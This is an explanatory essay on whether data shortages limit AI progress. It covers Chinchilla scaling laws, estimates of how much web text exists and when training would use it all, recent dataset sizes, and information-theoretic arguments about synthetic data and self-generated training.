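# Whether data constraints on AI progress are a solvable engineering problem or a fundamental barrier

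## What a data constraint is and what would make it a barrier

A modern AI system learns most of what it can do from examples. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts out as a large collection of numbers, which its developers adjust by running the program over text that people wrote. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts. The report lists data as one of three inputs behind AI progress, along with computing power and better algorithms.

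A data constraint is any shortage of training material that keeps an AI system below the level it would otherwise reach. Training datasets have been growing 2.5 times larger each year, much faster than the amount people write. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected in its 2024 revision that, if trends continued, training datasets would roughly match the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Researchers disagree about whether the present shortage will stop progress, slow it, or prove to be a solvable technical problem.

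### How a language model learns from text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One token is roughly 0.8 of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel comes to about 125,000 tokens. The model's adjustable numbers are its parameters. Gopher, a large model DeepMind described in 2021, had 280 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens trillions of times over a full training run.

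Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The scale is logarithmic. At a loss of 2.5, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 per cent on (geometric) average, and at 2.1 about 12 per cent. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A developer with one trillion tokens can train on four trillion by running four epochs, though three quarters of them are repeats.

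Pretraining produces a general predictor of text, which developers then refine. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a program or a human judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also use synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model or a program. People cite both methods when arguing that the shortage of human text matters less than it seems, because neither needs a person to write the answer first.

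### Why more compute calls for more data

The worry about data rests largely on one result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses. Such a formula is a scaling law, and this one usually goes by the name of the model that tested it, Chinchilla:

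L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, which would often be wrong about the next word because language is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added because the model was trained on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. The other letters are constants estimated from the measured losses.

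Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and loss is lowest at a split where neither term dominates. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

A small example shows the effect. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitting program behind the original constants had stopped too early, so the example uses the paper's corrected values: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658. The first row is a small model at 20 tokens per parameter. The other two rows each use a hundred times as much compute, one for a larger model with more text and the other for a larger model with the same amount of text.

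| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.24 |

The bottom row shows the effect of a data constraint. Without any new text, the extra compute still produces about 70 per cent of the improvement. But the next hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.18 if text grows too and by only 0.06 if it does not, because no increase in model size removes the 0.356. On this formula, a shortage of text makes further improvement progressively harder, but learning never suddenly stops.

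The data requirement becomes hard to meet at the largest scales. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

Before 2022 few developers had reason to worry about a shortage of data. An earlier scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied that a tenfold increase in compute required only 1.8 times as much text, and most large models of the time trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6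 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 per cent.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for minimising loss on a given training budget, which is often not the developer's goal. Small models are cheaper to run for customers, so developers often train them on far more data than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. That comes to about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 160 billion under the rule.

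The formula is also least reliable where text is scarcest. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the size and data terms separately produces errors of several per cent when a model is very large or very small for its dataset, because extra parameters help more when extra text comes with them. The bottom row of the table is a case of this kind, so its 2.24 may be inaccurate. At the largest compute budgets, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of 100 between the paper's amended law and the Chinchilla form. Since C ≈ 6ND, the amount of text needed for such a budget differs by a factor of ten. Forecasts of when text will run out should allow for at least that much uncertainty in demand.

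The 2022 law also treats every token as new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repeated epochs that grows with the model's size relative to its stock of unique text.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

D measures only the number of tokens, but a developer can be short of data in other ways. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage and credits the division to Herbie Bradley.

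A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data contains examples of the right skills, but the examples are poor. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems would help, and so would throwing out the worst material. A shortage of coverage means the data does not show the skill at all. Forethought's examples are operating factory machines and building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Existing data contains plenty of finished spreadsheets but no record of the steps that led to them.

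The scaling law directly accounts only for the quantity of data. Its constants apply to one mixture of text and one way of training, and better text changes them. As one sign of this, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls when the text is of higher quality. But quality is hard to define in advance. Villalobos and colleagues found no accepted measure, so they used a working definition in which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance.

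The law leaves out coverage almost entirely. Researchers measure loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training text, so a model can approach the floor E on everything people have published without learning how to run a lathe. If the skills that matter next depend on material that was never on the web, neither plentiful text nor an exhausted web would show whether data is an obstacle.

### Four things a barrier might be

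Suppose a developer wants a model to build financial spreadsheets but lacks recordings of people doing it. Four obstacles could be responsible, and they require different responses.

The information may not exist, or nobody may be able to get it. If an analyst built a spreadsheet ten years ago and kept no notes, the steps may be impossible to recover. The floor E is a clearer example, because if nothing in a passage determines the next word, more text won't determine it either. Such obstacles are fundamental because money, permission and ingenuity cannot remove them. They are also rarer than they first appear. For example, the analyst's lost steps matter little if another analyst can build a similar spreadsheet and record the screen while doing it.

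At that point the obstacle is cost. Analysts charge for their time, and more data brings diminishing returns. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much text, and halving it again takes 6.7 times as much as that. Eventually the next improvement is worth less than it costs, and a sensible developer stops paying. A cost barrier is not fundamental, because nothing in physics or information theory forbids going on, but it can last for decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares stalled progress to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons.

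The recordings may also exist but be unavailable because the bank that owns them refuses to share them. Forethought reports that refusal is the default today, and that developers win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Copyright and privacy law can also keep data out of reach. A contract or a statute can remove these barriers, so they are a matter of bargaining and politics. Until that happens, a developer that obeys the law may be as constrained as if the data did not exist.

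The last possibility is that we lack a method for learning from less data. A trainee analyst learns the job from a modest number of examples, while a model trained by present methods may need vastly more. This is an engineering problem, and there is some reason to expect it to be solved, since human learners show that better sample efficiency (reaching a given skill from less data) is possible in principle. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise treated the exponents in their law as something that future models and training approaches should try to raise. A proof that no method could do better than present ones would make the constraint a fundamental barrier.

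One could tell these obstacles apart by changing one factor at a time. If progress on a skill resumes when a developer spends more on data, with the same methods and legal access, the obstacle was cost. If a developer that licenses a body of records pulls ahead of equally well-funded rivals on exactly the skills those records cover, the obstacle was permission. If a new method reaches the same performance with fewer human-written tokens, the obstacle was the old method.

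A fundamental barrier has no such positive sign. The closest would be several teams with ample money and access, using quite different methods, that all level off at the same point. Even that would be weak evidence, because the next method might succeed. Repeated failures can therefore never quite prove that a particular shortage is fundamental, though one success would refute it. New AI models seldom provide clear evidence either way, since each generation tends to combine more compute, different data and new techniques. Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence, but at much smaller scale.

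### Slowing without stopping

A data constraint can hinder AI progress without ending it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish fundamental limitations, which would hold progress on a plateau for some years or more, from frictions, which would slow it. They cannot rule out a slowdown from scarce data in the coming years. They think the shortage may prove to be a friction if developers can generate data about as fast as compute grows, through simulation and models' own practice, but whether developers can do this is an empirical question.

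Forethought makes a related argument that data scarcity can delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. Three successive advances might take 12, 6 and 3 months with unlimited data. If scarcity made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. This argument assumes that scarcity slows each advance by the same factor. If it instead doubled the time for the first advance, quadrupled it for the second and multiplied it by eight for the third, each would take 24 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

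## How much text exists and when training would use it all

The forecast of a shortage between 2026 and 2032 comes from a simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated how much text the public web holds and how much of it is worth training on, then worked out when datasets would grow that large.

### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index, the set of pages its search engine can return. They recorded how many results Google reported for each of 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web documents. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval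 from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which developers build most open training datasets. The average page there has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, where a byte is roughly one English letter. A token takes up about 4 bytes. So the calculation is:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

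The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range, drew values at random many times and took the median of the results. The ranges are lopsided (a token might take as few as 2 bytes but is unlikely to take more than 5), which probably explains the difference. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction.

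As a check, they also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled that estimate by the number of internet users in each of the other years and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound on the indexed web.

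The stock of text grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep writing. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also limit the index to save money, or the method of estimating its size may miss growth outside the West. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. The exact rate matters little, because they calculate that if the stock grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the proportional difference after a decade would only be about as large as one year's growth in training datasets.

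### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is poor training material. In 2023 Penedo and colleagues filtered Common Crawl and removed duplicates to make a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, which outperformed hand-picked collections. Marion and colleagues got their best results by filtering harder still, keeping only 10 per cent of the original text. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to use.

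Villalobos and colleagues then allowed for training on the same data more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They capped the gain at 5 times, because reaching 15 would take a wastefully large number of passes through the data.

If we take values near the middle of both ranges, 20 per cent of 510 trillion gives about 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and repetition triples its value to the equivalent of 300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues call this the effective stock, and their published estimate is also 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

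Changes in what counts as usable text have affected this number more than new writing has. In 2022 the same team estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The team later said that this version had projected the stock would run out by 2024, although Fortune (2024) reported the date as 2026. Researchers then found that well-filtered web text could outperform curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, so some current estimates differ thirtyfold.

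### Working out the date

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If the trend continued, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Growing from 10 trillion to 300 trillion would take 3.9 years, which is consistent with the paper's median date of 2028 for using all the text.

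A second projection started from compute. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and substituting this into C = 6ND gives:

D = √(20C/6)

Datasets grow with the square root of compute. A projection based on this relationship follows the historical trend until about 2030, then falls below it because chips, electricity and money limit how far compute can grow. Villalobos and colleagues gave this projection and an extrapolation of the historical trend equal weight.

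By the time they cross, the paper projects an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would grow by the remaining factor of 100 in just under three years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so this calculation also gives a date of 2028.

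The date when training would use all the text is less uncertain than the size of the stock, because demand grows exponentially. With 1,000 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, developers would have only 2.6 more years. The 2024 estimate of the stock was thirty times the 2022 estimate, but this moved the projected date by only four years. The 80 per cent interval for the date is 2026 to 2032. Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that natural text will run out around 2029.

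Developers would run out of text sooner if they overtrained their models, which means using more tokens per parameter than recommended. At five times the recommended ratio, a given compute budget needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, so the stock runs out about a year earlier, at roughly 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would run out by 2025 if developers used a hundred times the recommended ratio.

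### Images, video and private messages

The same paper estimates several other stocks, before any adjustment for quality or repetition.

| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines cannot reach | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | not given |
| Video | 1,350 | not given |

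The figures for images and video are very rough. Villalobos and colleagues count an image as 30 tokens, a compromise between one estimate of 3 and the hundreds that image-processing programs use, and they count a second of video as one image. Their video figure also seems too low given their assumptions. YouTube users upload 500 hours of video a minute, and YouTube accounts for about 7 per cent of internet traffic. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would imply about 4,000 trillion tokens for the whole web, three times the figure in the table. But if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, tripling the data would make it last only 15 months longer.

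Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of text, and messaging apps about as much again. Adding this private text to a high estimate for the indexed web gives 3,000 trillion tokens, which they think would delay a shortage of training text by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use most of the private text, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and competing companies each hold a part of the total. Social media posts are also probably worse training material than web pages.

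### Did datasets keep growing?

More than two years of new models now allow a partial test of the 2.4-fold trend. The table compares the trend with the number of tokens in training runs. The counts up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's database, and the later ones come from the developers.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 10 |
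| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 | 24 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 | 58 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8 | 58 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | 12.5 | 58 |
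| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | November 2026 | 22 | 58 |

The largest datasets stayed above the trend until the spring of 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate of growth is 3.7-fold a year, higher than the original 2.4-fold. But none of the 2026 models in the table used as much text as Qwen3 did in April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens, a little over twice the total for DeepSeek-V3 about eighteen months earlier, so DeepSeek's datasets grew about 1.7-fold a year.

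Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, which would change this picture if correct. But OpenAI did not publish an exact count, and the number is close to the model's estimated compute divided by six times its active parameters. It was probably calculated from compute, so it is weak evidence about how much text OpenAI used.

Token counts also do not measure human text very well. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. The count also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens by its own method, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion by the other methods it compares.

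A bigger difficulty is that developers of the strongest models mostly keep their token counts secret, and the open models in the table used much less compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Its training therefore took roughly 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. A developer with Grok 4's compute who followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. So the largest closed models may well have stayed on the trend while the open ones fell behind.

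Even if growth has slowed everywhere, a shortage of text may not be the reason. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to companies running out of chips and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* gives more weight to text as the limit on training. This 2026 paper divides the available web text by the amount that a compute budget calls for. Compute is the limit until this ratio falls below 1, when text becomes the limit. The paper projects a ratio of about 0.1 at the next frontier, where training would use a hundred times the compute and need ten times the data. This implies that the ratio is near 1 today.

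The figures from Villalobos and colleagues suggest a little more room. With 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, there was about 2.4 times the 41 trillion needed for a run the size of Grok 4. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the need passed the supply in the second half of 2026. That date is rough, because the size of the web is uncertain by a factor of four, and it assumes no text is repeated. With repetition, 2028 is still a plausible date for using all the text. The projection that heavy overtraining would use up the stock by 2025 looks wrong, at least for the models with published counts, which used around a tenth of the effective stock.

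### Chinese text ran short earlier

Some languages have much less text than English. Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, according to a commonly quoted figure. That share of the estimated indexed web is 6.6 trillion tokens, or about 4 trillion after the same adjustments for quality and repetition. On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest training datasets passed that size in 2023, so a developer training at that scale on Chinese web text alone would have run out that year.

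The true share may well be higher. Measurements of this kind vary widely, and Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of the English share of the web that range from 20 to 59 per cent. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps that search engines cannot read. China's plan for national datasets is partly an attempt to collect more of the text that exists.

Chinese developers have also trained on other languages. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. Korean developers face a similar shortage. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that is 73 per cent English in the first stage and 90 per cent in the last.

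This is fairly good evidence that a shortage of text in one language does not prevent developers from training a strong model, because much of what a model learns from English is useful in Chinese or Korean. It is weaker evidence about a shortage of all human text, because Chinese developers could use the much larger stock in other languages, and there is no extra human text to add once every language is included.

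### What happens when the stock runs out

Counting tokens can show roughly when one source will run out, but not whether AI progress depends on that source. Villalobos and colleagues did not claim that it could. They expected developers to get around the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, or methods that learn more from the same text. They reasoned that companies would put much more money into these alternatives as text became scarce relative to compute. In their summary, they write, "we expect such efforts to succeed".

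Their argument for this was mostly qualitative, but they did report that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If all of that improvement came from using data more efficiently, it would roughly cancel the 2.4-fold growth in demand, but nobody knew what share of it did.

Villalobos and colleagues also calculated what would happen if none of the alternatives succeeded. Using the corrected Chinchilla formula, they held the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and kept enlarging the model. The gains eventually equalled those from as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text, but required between a hundred and a thousand times as much compute. They estimated that progress could continue this way for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off.

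Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, roughly four times the effective stock of public text. The report says finding the data may be challenging but "should be surmountable" with synthetic and multimodal data. Counts of existing text can't confirm that judgement because it depends on new sources of data.

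## What learning theory says about scarce data

Unlike a count of existing text, a mathematical proof could show that a data shortage must stop AI progress, provided it covered every possible way of learning. People have made three such arguments: that a larger model cannot make up for missing text, that a model's own output can teach it nothing new about the world, and that no learner can work out facts nobody recorded. The mathematics behind each is mostly sound, but people disagree about how much it covers.

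### Can a larger model replace missing text?

In the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, enlarging the model shrinks only the size term, A/N^α. A bigger model therefore reduces the amount of text a developer needs, but only up to a limit, which can be calculated in a few lines.

Start with a model that splits its compute budget in the best way between size and text. Compute is about 6ND, so a developer can pay for 1 per cent more parameters by using 1 per cent fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by about α per cent of its value and raises the data term by about β per cent of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel:

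α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they add (1 + β/α) · B/D^β to the loss. Now let the model grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The data term can then be as large as both terms were before, and the loss will be the same. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that achieves this:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

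This ratio is about 8.5 with the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28). With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is about 7.1, so even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the text.

The table uses the corrected constants to show how the saving shrinks. It starts from a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which has a predicted loss of 2.13.

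| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same loss | Compute relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 |
| 100 billion | 58 billion | 2.9 |
| 1 trillion | 38 billion | 19 |
| Unlimited | 28 billion | Unlimited |

This derivation still holds if size and data interact, as Videau and colleagues found they do. Their formula adds a size term and a data term and raises the sum to a power. Two models with the same loss must still have the same sum, and the best split of compute meets the same condition, so the ratio has the same form with different constants. The exponents in their paper give ratios from about 3 to 14, depending on the set of training runs and the formula.

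The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this result, rounded to 10, in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, to argue that being smaller than brains is not the only reason models need more data than people. Patel estimated that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data, a gap too large for greater size to close, and concluded that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

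The ratio applies only to models that began with the best split of compute between size and data, and many did not. Llama 3 8B was trained on so much text for its size that its predicted size term is more than five times its data term. On the corrected constants, a model of unlimited size could match it with about 90 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer than Llama used. That figure is very uncertain, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. But it suggests that much of such a model's training text only makes up for its small size. This weakens Patel's argument somewhat, although a factor of 170 is still well short of thousands.

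A more serious problem is that α and β were measured for only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data term for a model that passes over its text once, making a limited number of small adjustments. They say that the data exponent for such a method can in theory be at most 1/2. At 1/2, halving the data term would take 4 times as much text, compared with 6.7 times with the corrected constants. A learner that worked differently might have a different exponent, or not follow this formula at all.

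### Does language itself set the rate of learning?

The case for a limit would be stronger if the scaling exponent came from language rather than from the training method. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived it from two properties of text.

The statistical link between two words has been found to weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−b. In a dataset of D tokens, chance produces apparent links with a strength of around D^−1/2, which hide any weaker real links. More text therefore lets a model use words further back, up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2b)).

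The other property is how much those extra words reduce uncertainty about the next word. That uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^−g. Given both properties, the loss above the floor should shrink as D^(−g/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values g = 0.325 and b = 0.88 give an exponent of 0.185. At that exponent, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Small models trained from scratch improved at close to the predicted rates.

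Cagnetta and colleagues write that their work "seems to indicate a fundamental limit" set by the dataset, but they also note that convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns at every position, can learn artificial languages with a nested structure from less data than the theory predicts. An assumption built into the learner can thus reveal structure that is too faint to show up in the links between pairs of words. Nobody knows whether this would work for natural language. The theory has also been tested only on a small scale, with models that used a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in more than 100,000.

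Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, trace the exponent to the training method instead. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities using the softmax function. As the model grows more confident, softmax makes each correction smaller. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the excess loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, whatever the text. Ordinary training uses new text at every step, so the effect of more steps can look like the effect of more data. They conclude that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further progress may come from more steps on the same text. But Lovelace and colleagues found that each extra pass through the same text does more damage than the one before, although changing one training setting removed about 70 per cent of the effect.

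These two theories can't both be right about what sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to vary with the text, while Liu and Gore expect it to be one third in every case. Until that is settled, neither theory can support a limit on all possible learners. The infinite-model calculation is good evidence that developers can't solve a data shortage just by making models larger, but it doesn't show what a better training method could do.

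### Can a model's own output teach it anything new?

If someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads, the estimated chance of heads is 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A program that imitates those tosses can produce a million more, and anyone who mistook them for real ones would calculate a standard error of only 0.05 points. But the program has no information about the coin beyond the original 100 tosses, so the real uncertainty is still about 5 points.

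The general form of this result is the data processing inequality. Let W be the part of the world in question, T the training data and M a model trained on it. The mutual information I(W;M) measures, in bits, how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about W. If training has no other access to W, then:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. It expresses the information about W in the data and the model together in two ways:

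I(W;T) + I(W;M|T) = I(W;M) + I(W;T|M)

The term I(W;M|T) is the information about W that the model would add for someone who already had the data. It is zero because training used only the data and some random numbers. The last term, I(W;T|M), cannot be negative, so I(W;M) cannot be larger than I(W;T).

The same reasoning applies when a model trains on its own output. The new model cannot contain more information about the world than the old one, and in practice it usually contains less, which is one explanation for model collapse. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline when they repeatedly trained a model on its own verdicts about whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to guess. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

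The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, made a version of this argument in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025). It described synthetic data as "merely a compressed form of the data it is derived from" and urged the US government to help open up private data instead.

For statistical estimates like the coin's bias, IFP's description is right. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that synthetic samples add no information about the original source beyond what the real sample contains. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares synthetic samples to an enlarged photograph, which has more pixels but no more resolution. They can still improve an estimate, because the program that generates them may smooth out random variation in a small dataset. That improvement comes from the program's built-in assumptions and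 disappears if they are wrong.

### What the inequality leaves out

Under the inequality, everything that follows from the data counts as already known, however much calculation it takes to work out. By this measure, someone who learns that 8,051 is the product of two primes has already learned that they are 83 and 97. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a complete list of best moves would add no information to the rules. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program given the rules and no human games, learned to play better than any person by practising against itself. What it learned was new to it and useful, even though the rules already implied it.

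Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for learners with limited computing time. Consider all the programs that can predict a dataset within the time allowed. Each offers a way to describe the data in two parts: the program itself, and the extra bits needed to specify the actual data given the program's predictions. Let P be such a program, |P| its length in bits and P(X) the probability it gives to the data X. The best program has the lowest total:

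|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E is the average over datasets from the same source. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, so it measures how much structure the learner can extract. The second part measures what still looks random. A list of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them better than one that gives each outcome a probability of one half. An endless repetition of 01 also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts all of it. Epiplexity is high when data contains many regularities that take a long program to capture.

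Finzi and colleagues tested whether calculation alone could create such data by using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not detect a pattern in the results. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more compute, and the data had high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of calculation to apply. Calculation can therefore produce data worth learning from, but it may also produce trivial patterns or noise.

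The theorems in the paper are weaker than its examples. They show that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but logarithmic growth is very slow, and the result depends on an unproven cryptographic assumption. High epiplexity also does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and AlphaZero shows that a program can improve greatly by training on data it generated itself.

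### Bringing in new information

The data processing inequality stops applying in its simple form when something outside the model affects its training. If S is an outside signal, such as the result of an experiment, Li and colleagues show that the upper limit rises:

I(W;T,S) = I(W;T) + I(W;S|T)

The added term is the information about the world that the signal provides and the data did not. Tossing the bent coin another 100 times would provide some of this information. In training, a model might use random variation to propose many battery designs, and a laboratory could select among them by measuring which ones hold their charge.

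Li and colleagues also count proof checkers and program tests as outside signals, but these often help in a different way from laboratory measurements. If the training data already contains the fixed rules that a proof checker applies, the checker adds no information in the strict sense. It does a calculation that the model cannot yet do reliably, which is the kind of benefit epiplexity describes. A laboratory measurement can supply a fact that no amount of calculation would have produced from the existing data.

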